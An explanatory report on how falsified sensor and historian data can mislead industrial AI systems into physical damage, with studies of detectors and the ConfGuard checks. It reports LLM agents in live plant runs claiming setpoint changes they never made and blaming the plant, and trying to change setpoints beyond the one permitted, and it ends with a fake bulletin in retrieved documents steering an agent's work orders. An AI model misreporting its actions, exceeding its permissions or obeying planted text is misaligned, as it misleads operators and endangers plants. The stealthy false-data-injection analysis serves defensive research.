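Cooling water flows at 50 m³/h and warms by 8 °C, so it removes 464 kW of heat. The flow meter reads 10% low, at 45 m³/h, so the software calculates 418 kW, and other models use that figure. One calculates that the reaction is running slowly and recommends a higher reactor temperature. Another falsely detects deposits blocking heat transfer and recommends cleaning the cooler. A third forecasts less product and recommends changing the delivery schedule.

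An operator could easily mistake three consistent recommendations for independent evidence, even though all three depend on one flow meter. The first recommendation is the dangerous one, because following it would heat a reaction already running at its normal rate.

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, mapped such dependencies in a real plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The plant's software calculates 16 quantities from its measurements. Six of them depend on two assumptions about the flow sensors, one of which is that a sensor is still accurate while a check is pending. Four depend on an assumed value for atmospheric pressure. With a map like this, engineers who find a bad sensor know which results to recalculate.

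Using more inputs can make an estimate more accurate but also more fragile. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) compared soft sensors for a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The six newer models, with 5 to 11 inputs, had typical errors of 0.104 to 0.110, compared with 0.121 for an existing model with three. Near the end of the test period, when operating conditions seemed to change, all six drifted away from the measurements, while the existing model performed well. A simple bias correction appeared to be enough to fix the newer models.

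### Experiments on learned controllers and assistants

Most of the evidence comes from simulation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a survey by Wang and Hong, who found that only 11% of the RL building-control studies they reviewed had run in real buildings.

*Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) fed faulty temperature readings to a simulated reinforcement learning controller for heating and cooling. The faults lasted up to five consecutive time steps, and the study recorded how often the indoor temperature left its permitted range.

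| Length of fault (steps) | One-zone building: time outside range | One-zone building: running cost | One-zone building, fault-tolerant version: time outside range | Second zone of a four-zone building: time outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 250.03 | 0.15% | 0.37% |
| 1 | 1.18% | 245.79 | 0.16% | 6.27% |
| 2 | 2.35% | 237.95 | 1.43% | 13.26% |
| 3 | 3.01% | 236.48 | 1.65% | 21.67% |
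| 4 | 3.16% | 237.67 | 1.10% | 29.57% |
| 5 | 4.17% | 231.25 | 1.87% | 33.53% |

The larger building was affected far more. In the one-zone building, running costs fell by 7.5% as temperature control got worse, so a manager who watched only the energy bill would have thought the controller was improving. The fault-tolerant version, with a learned temperature predictor, prevented more than half of the violations when the fault lasted longest.

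However, a wrong decision does not always lead to a bad outcome. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated 20 building zones for 30 days. The controller used a fixed rule, not a learned model, and increased ventilation when the carbon dioxide reading reached 1,000 parts per million. Its decisions differed from those of a controller with perfect information 2.59% of the time with normal sensor drift and 7.00% of the time with eight times the drift, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed with the greater drift.

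The set-up partly explains this mild result. Under normal drift, needless and missed increases in ventilation were almost equally common, so their effects could largely cancel, whereas an attacker would push the readings in one direction. The controller also had limited influence over carbon dioxide, which was above 1,000 ppm 41.3% of the time with perfect information and 48.2% of the time with no extra ventilation.

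Vyas and Mercangöz tested LLM agents on 20 fault scenarios in their simulated chemical plant, five of which included the pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar low. With that fault alone and no agent, the plant stopped after about three hours. The immediate cause was too much liquid at the bottom of a distillation column, which is separate from the reactor with the false sensor. A plausible explanation is that the pressure interlock cut off the reactor's heating, and unreacted liquid then built up downstream.

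The agents could change setpoints and start spare pumps. The table shows how often the plant stopped when one model, GPT-5 nano, could make repeated decisions under different checks.

| Check on each proposed action | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| No agent | 18 |
| Agent, limited only to permitted commands and ranges | 9 |
| Second call to the same LLM, acting as judge | 11 |
| 30-minute simulation of the action | 5 |
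| Fixed rules on evidence, hazards and authority | 5 |
| Fixed rules plus a 30-minute simulation | 6 |

The agents did more good than harm overall, even with imperfect information. Adding an LLM judge made the results slightly worse. With Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model tested, it raised the number of stops from 13 to 15.

These totals cover every kind of fault, so they do not measure how well the agents coped with the false pressure. The simulation checks started from an exact copy of the simulated plant's true state, which no real plant could provide, so a false sensor could mislead the agent but not the check. The researchers ran each combination only once, and they paused the plant while the agent worked, so a slow answer had no effect on the plant.

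Joo and Kim used records from their real air-handling plant to test whether misleading data would cause LLM agents to make mistakes. They gave four models nine tasks, including one in which a humidity sensor's label suggested the wrong location. Given only sensor names, units and quality flags, the agents avoided the most tempting mistake 60.5% of the time. Given a written description of the plant, including known sensor faults, they avoided it 80.2% of the time.

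One task used a real incident in which a humidity reading that stayed at 0% set off a series of equipment stops. Agents whose instructions included the lesson from that incident always identified the trigger. Agents without the lesson earned a third of the available marks for identifying it, although they could search the journal that contained the original entry.

The same study measured physical results in 14 live runs, with no false readings added. The agents had to raise a temperature or a dew point (a measure of moisture) by changing one permitted setpoint, and they reached the target range in 12 runs. Fixed software checked each command and refused 25 of the 61, mostly because the agent had tried to change a setpoint other than the permitted one.

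In at least four runs, the agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent reported five changes over more than three hours in which it issued no command, and when it found the setpoint unchanged, it attributed the difference to the plant. An operator who relied on those reports would have been misinformed even though every sensor was working. The software that checked the commands did not check the sensor readings they were based on, so it could have accepted a setpoint based on a false temperature if the change stayed within its limits.

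## How a wrong recommendation becomes physical damage

Physical damage requires five events in sequence: false data reaches the AI system, the system produces a wrong forecast or setpoint, a person or another system acts on it, the equipment leaves its safe range, and the protection that should stop the process fails. Stopping any one of them prevents the accident, but the time available to do so varies from minutes to months.

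### A deferred bearing repair

On day 0, the worn bearing in the hypothetical compressor plant has 10 days left before it fails, but false vibration records lead the model to estimate 40. The planners order a new bearing only when the estimate drops below 14 days, so they don't order one. Even if the estimate then falls by one day each day, it will not drop below 14 until day 27, 17 days after the bearing fails.

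For the first week the trouble is hard to see, because extra cooling keeps the oil at 65 °C. On day 8 the cooling valve is fully open and the oil starts to warm. On day 10 the bearing's surface breaks up, and within minutes the shaft shakes hard enough to strike the parts around it. If a separate vibration switch stops the compressor, the plant loses a bearing and several days of production while it waits for a spare. If the switch fails, the shaft may wreck the seals and let gas escape.

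The sequence takes ten days. For most of that time, a technician could stop it by noticing the valve position or testing the oil, but in the last few minutes stopping it depends on automatic protection.

### Insufficient cooling

A second invented plant has a reactor whose cooling-water setpoint comes directly from an AI system. At 80 °C the reaction gives off 500 kW of heat and the water removes all of it, so the temperature is steady. Then the temperature recorded in the historian drops below the true value. The AI system cuts the water flow by a fifth, and the flow controller holds the new setpoint exactly. The water now removes only 400 kW.

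The other 100 kW heats 10 tonnes of liquid, and each tonne needs 2,500 kJ to warm by one degree:

warming rate = 100 kJ/s ÷ (10 × 2,500 kJ/°C) = 0.004 °C/s, or 0.24 °C a minute.

At that rate the liquid would take about an hour to reach its limit of 95 °C. But most reactions speed up as they get hotter. If this one gives off twice as much heat for every extra 10 °C, the warming rate at temperature *T* is

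(500 × 2^((T − 80)/10) − 400) ÷ 25,000 °C/s.

| Temperature | Time since the flow was cut |
|---|---|
| 80 °C | 0 minutes |
| 85 °C | 12 minutes |
| 90 °C | 17 minutes |
| 95 °C (limit) | 19 minutes |
| 110 °C | 23 minutes |

An operator who notices the problem at 90 °C has less than three minutes before the reactor passes its limit. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because the water would remove more heat as the liquid warmed. But as is typical of reactions that heat themselves, most of the time the operator has to decide passes while the temperature still looks nearly normal.

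### When the probabilities multiply

Engineers often estimate the chance of an accident by multiplying the chances of the steps that lead to it. One common method, layers of protection analysis (LOPA), gives each independent safeguard a probability of failure. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, notes that a joint industry and regulator group suggested LOPA for fuel depots after the 2005 Buncefield explosion.

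Suppose, with invented numbers, that false data has already reached an AI system. The chance that its output is dangerously wrong is 0.5, the chance that someone follows a wrong output is 0.6, and the chance that the protection then fails is 0.02:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.006.

About six such episodes in 1,000 would end in damage. However, the multiplication works only if each number is the probability of that step *given that the earlier ones have happened*. The 0.02 might come from routine tests in which the protection received true readings. If the protection uses the same false sensor as the AI system, it receives a safe value and has no reason to act. Its chance of failure approaches 1, and the result becomes

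0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.3.

That is 50 times the first answer, with the same equipment. Even a modest chance of sharing the false value matters. If *c* is the chance that it also reaches the protection, then

chance that protection fails = c + (1 − c) × 0.02.

With *c* at only 0.1, this comes to 0.118, and the chance of damage rises from 0.006 to about 0.035. Spending money to lower the 0.02 would achieve little in such a plant, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared reading. The 0.6 may also be too low, since an operator whose screen shows the same false value has less reason to reject the advice.

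### What each kind of protection catches

A safety instrumented system acts when a reading from one of its own sensors passes a limit. In the reactor example, it might shut off the raw material feed at 95 °C. In the common type of relief valve, a spring holds the valve shut until the pressure inside the vessel pushes it open, so false data cannot stop it from opening. Inspections depend on a person examining the equipment.

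| Protection | What it catches well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instrumented system | A rapid change in something it measures | Damage below its limit, damage it has no sensor for, and any change its sensor misreports |
| Relief valve | Excess pressure | Wear, overheating without a rise in pressure, and danger from the material it releases |
| Inspection | Wear, cracks and corrosion | Anything that develops between inspections |

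Slow damage is the largest gap in automatic protection. Suppose a rubber seal should last four years at 80 °C, but a wrong setpoint holds the vessel at 90 °C. As a rough rule, many materials age twice as fast for each extra 10 °C, so the seal would last about two years. Neither the safety instrumented system nor the relief valve would activate, because the temperature stays below the 95 °C trip limit and the pressure stays normal.

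An inspection after 18 months would probably find the worn seal. But plants often adopt predictive maintenance so that they can inspect equipment when needed instead of on fixed dates. If a plant also uses the model's forecast to schedule the seal's inspection, false data can delay that inspection. Keeping a few inspections on fixed dates provides a check that doesn't depend on the data.

### Texas City: a level reading that fell as the tower filled

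On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. No AI or attack was involved. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), shows how a false reading can contribute to a disaster even when no one has compromised the controller.

Operators restarting a 52-metre distillation tower pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours while almost none came out, because an operator had closed the outlet valve, contrary to the written procedure. The level transmitter covered only a short span near the bottom of the tower, so it could not show the liquid's true height once the liquid rose above that span. The reading should then have stayed at its maximum, but it declined.

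| Time | Level on the operators' screen | Level that the CSB calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The transmitter was calibrated incorrectly. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, its setting came from data sheets that had probably not been updated since 1975. Once liquid covered the instrument, the reading depended on the liquid's density, which fell as the furnace heated it. The false reading seemed correct to the operator at the control board, who expected the level to drop as the tower warmed and believed the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range.

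Other sources of information failed too. A separate high-level alarm never sounded, the glass for checking the level by eye had been unreadable for years, and a flow meter showed liquid leaving when probably none was. Operators had reported the faulty transmitter before the restart, but supervisors decided there was too little time to repair it and planned to do so afterwards. The decision to defer this repair was part of the chain of events, although it was made by people rather than a model.

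The tower's three relief valves opened at about 13:14 and in six minutes released about 196,500 litres of flammable liquid into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The liquid shot out of the top of the stack and evaporated, and the vapour exploded at 13:20. The valves relieved the pressure, as intended, but the disposal system moved the danger to an area where people were working. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) notes that since 2014 the industry standard has required safer alternatives to open-air release where a vapour cloud could explode.

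The CSB blamed organisational failures at every level of BP, including cost-cutting, poor training and fatigue. An accurate level reading might have prevented the explosion, but so might a flare to burn off the released vapour or an operator who followed the procedure.

### Buncefield: three alarms on one gauge

The disaster at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, on 11 December 2005 is an even clearer case of shared measurement. *Buncefield*, an account by the British regulator, the COMAH Competent Authority, describes a tank filling with petrol overnight. At 03:05 its gauge stuck, and the level on the screen stopped rising while the tank kept filling.

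The tank had three high-level alarms set at different heights, but all used that gauge. The reported level stayed below all three settings, so none sounded. An independent switch at a higher level should have closed the incoming pipelines, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. The installers apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering.

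Petrol was overflowing by 05:37, two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour exploded just after 06:01. Over 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days.

One stuck gauge disabled all three alarms, and it had stuck 14 times since the end of August. An analyst who gave each alarm a made-up failure chance of 0.1 and treated the three as independent would miss this shared cause and calculate the chance of all three failing as 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The independent switch did not share the gauge's fault, but independence did not protect it from a fault of its own that went undetected in routine tests.

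The depot's gauge system could also have exposed the stuck gauge. According to JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the system could compare a tank's expected and measured movement and raise an alarm if they disagreed, but this function was apparently not set up correctly for the tank that night.

Control Global's trade-press blog post *False process sensor data can be catastrophic but are not adequately addressed* (2024) describes two cases in which ordinary control equipment responded to a false measurement. Three days after the Buncefield overfill, the upper reservoir at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric site in Missouri, collapsed. Its level sensors had come loose and read low, so remotely operated pumps kept filling the reservoir until water ran over the top. At a Florida power plant, one faulty voltage sensor caused a turbine controller to swing the plant's output by 200 MW.

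### How often people follow wrong advice

The operators at Texas City and Buncefield were reading instruments, not following an AI system's recommendations. Laboratory experiments are better evidence of how people treat automated advice, although the best-known ones come from aviation research.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flight task that involved watching gauges and responding to events. Some students also had a usually accurate computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted them.

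The missed events resemble suppression, and the wrong actions resemble an operator entering an unsafe setpoint. But the participants were students, and experienced plant operators may know their equipment well enough to doubt bad advice. However, the students had correct gauges they could have checked. If a false sensor reading fed both the AI and the gauges, the gauges would match the bad advice.

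Training can help. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 24 people on a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Neither experiment measured how often plant operators follow an AI system working from falsified data, so any figure for that step, including the 0.6 in the earlier calculation, is an assumption.

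### Why false alarms also do harm

A false alarm can cause harm even though it makes operators more cautious than a suppressed alarm would. They may shut the plant down needlessly, and stopping and restarting it has risks of its own. The CSB cites a 1996 analysis in which Amoco, the Texas City refinery's previous owner, found that incidents were ten times more likely during startup than in normal operation. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, put the figure at five times. If these are rates per hour, a one-day restart carries as much risk as five to ten days of normal operation.

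Needless repairs can also damage healthy equipment. A crew that opens a sound compressor may let dirt in or refit the shaft slightly out of line. Buncefield's gauge started sticking after the tank returned from maintenance in August 2005, but nobody ever identified the cause, so the timing does not prove that the maintenance was responsible. The link is stronger for the independent switch, because staff left its lever unsecured after periodic tests, which disabled the switch.

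The most serious effect of false alarms may be that crews stop trusting the model. Suppose a hypothetical plant makes 1,000 pump checks a week, 10 of them on pumps with real faults. The model catches 9 of the faults and raises false alarms on 5% of the 990 healthy checks, or about 50, so roughly one alarm in seven is genuine. If manipulated readings raise the false-alarm rate to 20%, there are 198 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 23 is genuine. The model still catches 9 faults out of 10, but a crew that has opened 20 healthy pumps may well ignore the next warning. If that warning is genuine, the fault goes unrepaired, just as it would if the alarm had been suppressed.

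CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Cary and Cebul's brief, warns that attackers could use false alarms in this way to make operators less responsive to a real attack. This is a prediction, but staff at the sites of both 2005 disasters had come to accept alarms as normal. At Texas City, one high-level alarm went off at 03:09 and stayed on until the explosion ten hours later. Operators routinely filled the tower past that alarm's level during startups. At Buncefield, supervisors sometimes let tanks fill beyond the "high" alarm, and occasionally beyond the "high-high" one.

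Suppression is still more dangerous in any single case, because it prevents the repair that would have prevented the damage. It is also harder to discover, because nobody is sent to check the machine. After a false alarm, someone does check, finds nothing wrong, and may start to question the data.

### Attacks that altered controllers

Most well-known sabotage of industrial equipment worked differently. Stuxnet, the operation against Iran's Natanz nuclear facility that came to light in 2010, altered the programs of the controllers that drove the centrifuges, which then, as Cary and Cebul put it, "failed without apparent cause". The malware also showed operators normal readings, which hid the damage but did not cause it. An engineer could in principle have found the change by comparing the controllers' programs with trusted copies, but the same comparison at Texas City or Buncefield would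 have revealed nothing.

Unauthorised commands also count as controller compromise. Control Global's *There have been many publicly documented control system cyberattacks* describes a 2000 attack at Maroochy, Australia, in which a man remotely operated sewage valves and released more than 250,000 gallons of raw sewage. A US government advisory of April 2026 described attackers linked to Iran who tampered with controllers' project files and the information on operators' screens. Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* (2026) notes that the advisory reported disruption and financial losses but no catastrophic physical failure.

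### Has tampered data misled an industrial AI into causing damage?

As of October 2026, no public report appears to document a case in which corrupted historian data or manipulated sensor inputs led an industrial AI to make a wrong recommendation that caused physical damage while the controller was intact. Each known incident lacks at least one of these elements.

*2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) attributes the 2025 grounding of the container ship *MSC Antonia* in the Red Sea to a state's jamming of GPS signals. It concludes that operators need several independent checks on important outside inputs. The grounding was a physical result of deliberate interference with data, but it involved a ship rather than an industrial plant, and the report's account of it does not mention an AI system.

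In February 2022, as Russian forces invaded Ukraine, radiation monitors at Chernobyl reported levels 3 to 600 times normal. According to a 2024 Control Global post, the pattern could not have come from real radioactivity and may have come from manipulated data. If so, the false alarm was deliberate, but the incident involved no AI and caused no reported equipment damage.

The 2005 malware fast16 comes closer in method. According to Security Affairs' *Fast16*, it altered specialised simulation software to produce wrong calculations, which could have affected work in fields such as structural engineering. An engineer who relied on those results might have built something unsafe, even if no one had tampered with a machine. However, fast16 changed the software rather than its input data, the software was not AI, and the article describes only potential effects.

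Ginter and colleagues counted 57 publicly known attacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 the year before. Most were probably ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, and many such attacks stop production without reaching the control equipment. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that attackers have since disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed those incidents to attackers' use of AI, but this leaves open whether any plant's own AI system received false data.

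The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has happened. Ginter and colleagues, one of whom works for a security vendor, count only public incidents and say their total is certainly too low. A bearing failure that followed a falsified forecast would also be easy to mistake for ordinary wear. To find the cause, investigators would have to compare the model's input data with an independent record.

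## Checking readings and predictions against physical limits

A plant can also make this kind of comparison while it is running. Software can check each reading, and each forecast based on it, against physical limits, other sensors or a model of the process. It can then send doubtful cases to a person before anyone acts on them.

### Limits on a single sensor

A range check rejects any value outside fixed limits. McCarthy and colleagues ran such checks on historian data from a small robotic test cell with four machining stations. The historian raised an alert if the temperature reached 29 °C or if a station's recorded mode was anything other than 0 or 1. Other rules compared two records and raised an alert if a station was machining with its door open or had stopped while the rest of the cell was running. The team triggered each fault from a menu and made no attempt to hide it, so the demonstration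 provides little evidence about whether these checks would catch false values that look plausible.

A range check misses many of those, as the altered bearing readings showed. A rate-of-change check is stricter, since it compares each reading with the one before. The invented reactor from the cooling example holds 10 tonnes of liquid, which must lose 25,000 kJ to cool by one degree. If its cooling system can remove at most 750 kW, the fastest possible fall in temperature, even with no reaction under way, is

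750 kJ/s ÷ 25,000 kJ/°C = 0.03 °C/s, or 1.8 °C a minute.

A historian record that drops by 4 °C in one minute must be wrong, because the actual temperature can't change that fast. But a false record that drops by 0.1 °C a minute reaches the same 4 °C error after 40 minutes without ever exceeding the limit on the rate of change.

Software can also check for readings that change too little, which may reveal a frozen sensor. This check works better on live readings than on compressed historian data.

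### Two meters on one pipe

A second sensor lets the software compare two readings of the same quantity. Suppose two flow meters on the same pipe both read 50 m³/h. The best estimate of the flow is their average, and each meter's residual is its reading minus that estimate.

| Case | Meter A | Meter B | Estimated flow | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 and 0 |
| A shifted by 4 | 54 | 50 | 52 | +2 and −2 |
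| Both shifted by 4 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 0 and 0 |

Shifting one meter by 4 m³/h creates a disagreement of 4 m³/h between the two meters and an error of 2 m³/h in the estimated flow. If both meters are shifted by the same amount, the shift creates no disagreement and the error in the estimate rises to 4 m³/h.

Comparing two meters can reveal an error but not which meter has it. A third meter can identify the faulty one, as long as the other two don't share the error. If A and B both read 54 and a correct meter C reads 50, the average is about 52.7. C then has the largest residual, −2.7 compared with +1.3 for A and B, so software that discards the reading with the largest residual would discard the only correct one.

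Extra meters add little protection if they can go wrong together, for example through a shared power supply, data connection or calibration mistake. Buncefield's three alarms had this weakness because they all relied on one gauge.

### Errors that fit the model

A residual test can also combine sensors that measure different things. For example, the level in a tank should rise by the amount that flows in minus the amount that flows out. The unused function in Buncefield's gauge system, which compared a tank's expected and measured movement, was such a test.

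Power grids use residual tests on a large scale. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, start from the standard model that a control centre uses to work out the condition of the grid from its meters:

z = Hx + e.

Here *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* is the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid, and *e* is the meters' ordinary error. The table of numbers *H* states how each reading depends on each unknown. There are normally more readings than unknowns. Software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, giving more weight to the more precise meters, and calculates the residual

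r = z − Hx̂.

The check raises an alert if the size of the residual, √(r₁² + r₂² + …), exceeds a threshold. In the flow-meter example, the only unknown is the flow, and *H* is a column of two ones. If each meter's ordinary error has a standard deviation of 1 m³/h, a threshold of 1.96 gives a false alarm on 5% of readings. Shifting meter A alone produces a residual of size √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83, above the threshold.

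Now suppose that someone adds a list of false amounts *a* to the readings. Liu and colleagues proved that the test cannot detect them if they fit the model, meaning that a = Hc for some list of numbers *c*. The estimate then moves by exactly *c*, and the two changes cancel:

new residual = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The residual is unchanged, so a stricter threshold would not help. Shifting both flow meters by 4 is the simplest case, with *c* equal to 4. The false readings describe a flow that could exist, and nothing in the readings shows that it doesn't.

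In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, falsifying the readings of 10 meters was usually enough for an attacker to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount. But Liu and colleagues point out that the attacker would need to know the grid's current layout, which changes often and which normally only control centre staff know. Many of the meters are in protected substations, and experienced operators might notice that something was wrong.

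The proof also relies on a simplified linear model of the grid, which becomes less accurate as grids get larger. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) reports the same weakness under the more exact nonlinear model and concludes that grids need other defences in addition to tests of whether measurements agree.

Protecting some meters from tampering can restore the test. In the two-meter example, if nobody can alter meter B, its false amount must be zero. Then *c* must also be zero, so any change to meter A leaves a residual. According to Liu and colleagues, Bobba and colleagues had already calculated a minimum number of meters that a grid would have to protect to prevent such attacks. Accidental faults are easier to catch, because when one sensor drifts, the related readings are unlikely to all change to match.

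### Adding up small errors

A residual can be too small to raise an alert on any single reading and still be harmful if it lasts. A cumulative sum, often called CUSUM, catches such errors by keeping a running total:

new sum = max(0, old sum + |r| − δ).

The allowance δ is slightly larger than the average residual in normal operation, so the sum usually stays near zero. When the sum passes a threshold, the software raises an alert and resets the sum to zero.

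In a hypothetical plant, the residual of a temperature sensor averages 0.7 °C, and a single-reading test raises an alert above 3 °C. A false value then holds the residual at 1.5 °C, so the single-reading test never raises an alert. In a cumulative-sum test with an allowance of 1 °C and a threshold of 5 °C, the sum grows by 0.5 °C with each reading and passes the threshold on the eleventh.

An attacker who knew these settings could hold the residual at 1 °C indefinitely. The sum still reduces the largest lasting error from 3 °C to about 1 °C, provided the expected temperature comes from an independent source. If the software predicts each reading from the previous one, false readings also shift the prediction, and errors of 1 °C can accumulate.

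Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, found that most earlier studies had tested each reading separately. They also criticised the usual way of scoring detectors because it is easy to invent attacks that a detector will catch; their own cumulative test caught all the random attacks they tried. They proposed instead measuring how much harm an attacker could do while undetected, with every detector set to the same false alarm rate. They used a water treatment test bed, data from a working system with more than 100 controllers, and simulations. By their measure, cumulative tests limited hidden attackers better than single-reading tests.

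The test bed's controller keeps the water's pH near 7 by switching an acid pump on and off. A pH below 5 would damage the filter membranes and pipes. When a falsely high pH reading kept the pump running, both tests raised an alert. In another trial, which manipulated the pump rather than a sensor, the pump kept running after commands to stop while its reported status showed that it had stopped. Only the cumulative test caught this. Urbina and colleagues found that false sensor values were easier to hide than pump manipulation.

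### Checking a forecast against the machine's history

Without a repair, a machine's remaining useful life (RUL) cannot rise, and it falls by one cycle for each cycle the machine runs. ConfGuard, which Arunkumar and colleagues designed and tested on the simulated C-MAPSS engines, checks a model's RUL estimates against this rule. This is a rate-of-change check on the forecast rather than on sensor readings.

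ConfGuard protects a maintenance agent, an LLM that receives the RUL estimate, looks up repair procedures and issues work orders. Before the agent sees a new estimate, the history check compares it with the median of up to 30 recent estimates that passed the same check. It first subtracts from each old estimate the number of cycles since the model made it.

In an invented example with only three past estimates, the model predicted 62, 60 and 61 remaining cycles when the engine was three, two and one cycles younger. Subtracting the cycles run since each estimate gives 59, 58 and 60, with a median of 59. A new estimate of 75 is 16 cycles above the median, and one of 90 is 31 cycles above it. With a threshold of 20 cycles, close to the one in the main experiment, the check would accept 75 and send 90 to a human planner.

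The full score is the largest of four numbers:

score = max(L − f, f − U, q − f, 0).

Here *f* is the new estimate. *L* is the median of the old estimates carried forward, so L − f is how far the new estimate has fallen below what the history allows. *U* is the same median, except that old estimates near the model's 125-cycle cap are carried forward without subtracting anything, because a healthy engine's estimates can properly stay near the cap for a long time. f − U is how far the new estimate has risen above *U*. The margin *q* is 27.9 cycles, chosen so that about 90% of true values fall within that distance of the estimate. q − f is how far the bottom of that range extends below zero, which is impossible for a remaining life.

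The median gives the history some protection from contamination, and an estimate that fails the check does not enter it.

Arunkumar and colleagues first tried a fixed range of 0 to 125 cycles, which failed for the same reason as a range check on a sensor. Raising a failing engine's estimate from 10 to 90 cycles moves it towards the middle of the range, where it looks normal, so the fixed range could never detect suppression.

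### Setting the threshold from clean histories

Estimates also fluctuate slightly without any manipulation, so the threshold has to allow for ordinary noise. Arunkumar and colleagues aimed to escalate no more than 5% of clean windows, meaning sets of readings that nobody had manipulated.

One way to set the threshold is to score many clean windows separately and choose the value that 5% of them exceed. When the history held only five estimates, the check escalated 14.0% of clean windows rather than the intended 5%. One reason is that neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so errors come in runs. Another is that rejected estimates never enter the history. If the engine's estimate has genuinely changed, the check keeps comparing new estimates with an outdated history and may reject those too.

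The method they adopted runs the whole check on complete engine histories. For each of *m* clean engines, it records the share of windows that the check would escalate, and it widens the threshold until

(share₁ + share₂ + … + shareₘ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) ≤ 0.05.

The 1 added to the numerator allows for the worst possible result on the next engine. It also sets a minimum number of engines. Even if every share is zero, 1 ÷ (*m* + 1) is at most 0.05 only when *m* is at least 19. A target of 1% would need at least 99 engines.

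The guarantee is an average over engines, so a single engine may escalate far more often. It also requires future engines to resemble those used to set the threshold. In simulated fleets that met this condition, the average escalation rate stayed between 2.1% and 3.4%. When the researchers set the threshold on one kind of fleet and used it on another, the average was 4.0%, but one of the ten repetitions reached 6.1%.

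Many plants would struggle to find complete, accurate histories for 19 similar machines.

### Results against one false step

The main test used 10,196 windows from the 100 test engines in the C-MAPSS set FD001. It assumed an attacker who knew the threshold, could move an estimate by up to 65 cycles, and had one chance to do so against an accurate history. A false alarm counted as reachable if, for an engine with more than 60 cycles left, the attacker could lower the estimate enough to trigger immediate maintenance. Suppression counted as reachable if, for an engine with fewer than 25 cycles left, the attacker could raise the estimate enough for the rule to require no action.

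| Check | Clean windows escalated | Healthy windows open to a false alarm | Near-failure windows open to suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | 0.4% | 52.9% | 15.1% |
| History of 5 estimates | 3.4% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| History of 10 estimates | 3.0% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| History of 30 estimates | 2.7% | 4.6% | 0.0% |

The comparison somewhat favors the history check, because the fixed range escalated far fewer clean windows. On ten other engines, Arunkumar and colleagues set both checks to escalate about 4.5% of clean windows. False alarms were then possible on 62.6% of healthy windows with the fixed range, compared with 8.2% with the history check.

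The history check's threshold is in cycles, so it limits the error that matters to the maintenance decision. A more conventional detector measured how unusual each window of sensor readings was, given how the sensors normally vary together, so its threshold did not directly limit how far the estimate could move. Against a fixed pattern like the one Basak and colleagues designed, this detector let no false alarms through, compared with 0.6% for the history check. But an attacker who knew the detector's threshold could cause a false alarm on 50.4% of healthy windows, typically by moving the estimate about 54 cycles without detection.

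The advantage was smaller on two harder datasets, FD004 and MetroPT-3. FD004 has more varied engines, and MetroPT-3 contains records from the only real machine in the study, the air-production unit of a Porto metro train.

| Data | Clean windows escalated | False alarm, fixed range | False alarm, history check | Suppression, fixed range | Suppression, history check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD004 | 3.0% | 22.1% | 3.8% | 80.8% | 9.9% |
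| MetroPT-3 | 7.5% | 99.8% | 10.4% | 50.0% | 18.3% |

On the metro unit, the threshold had to be 2.5 days wide to tolerate the model's noise, although the maintenance decision depends on whether the unit has 2 days left. The records contain only two failures, far fewer than the 19 histories the guarantee requires, and the check exceeded its 5% target. These results are probably more typical of an ordinary plant than the FD001 results, because many plants have noisy forecasts and few failures to learn from.

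### A separate check on the agent's decision

An agent can make a bad decision even when its estimate is correct. ConfGuard's second check mainly defends against false text in the documents the agent retrieves. In one example, a fake manufacturer's bulletin instructs the agent to order immediate replacement. The agent does so while correctly reporting that the engine has about 70 cycles left, so a check on that number would find nothing wrong.

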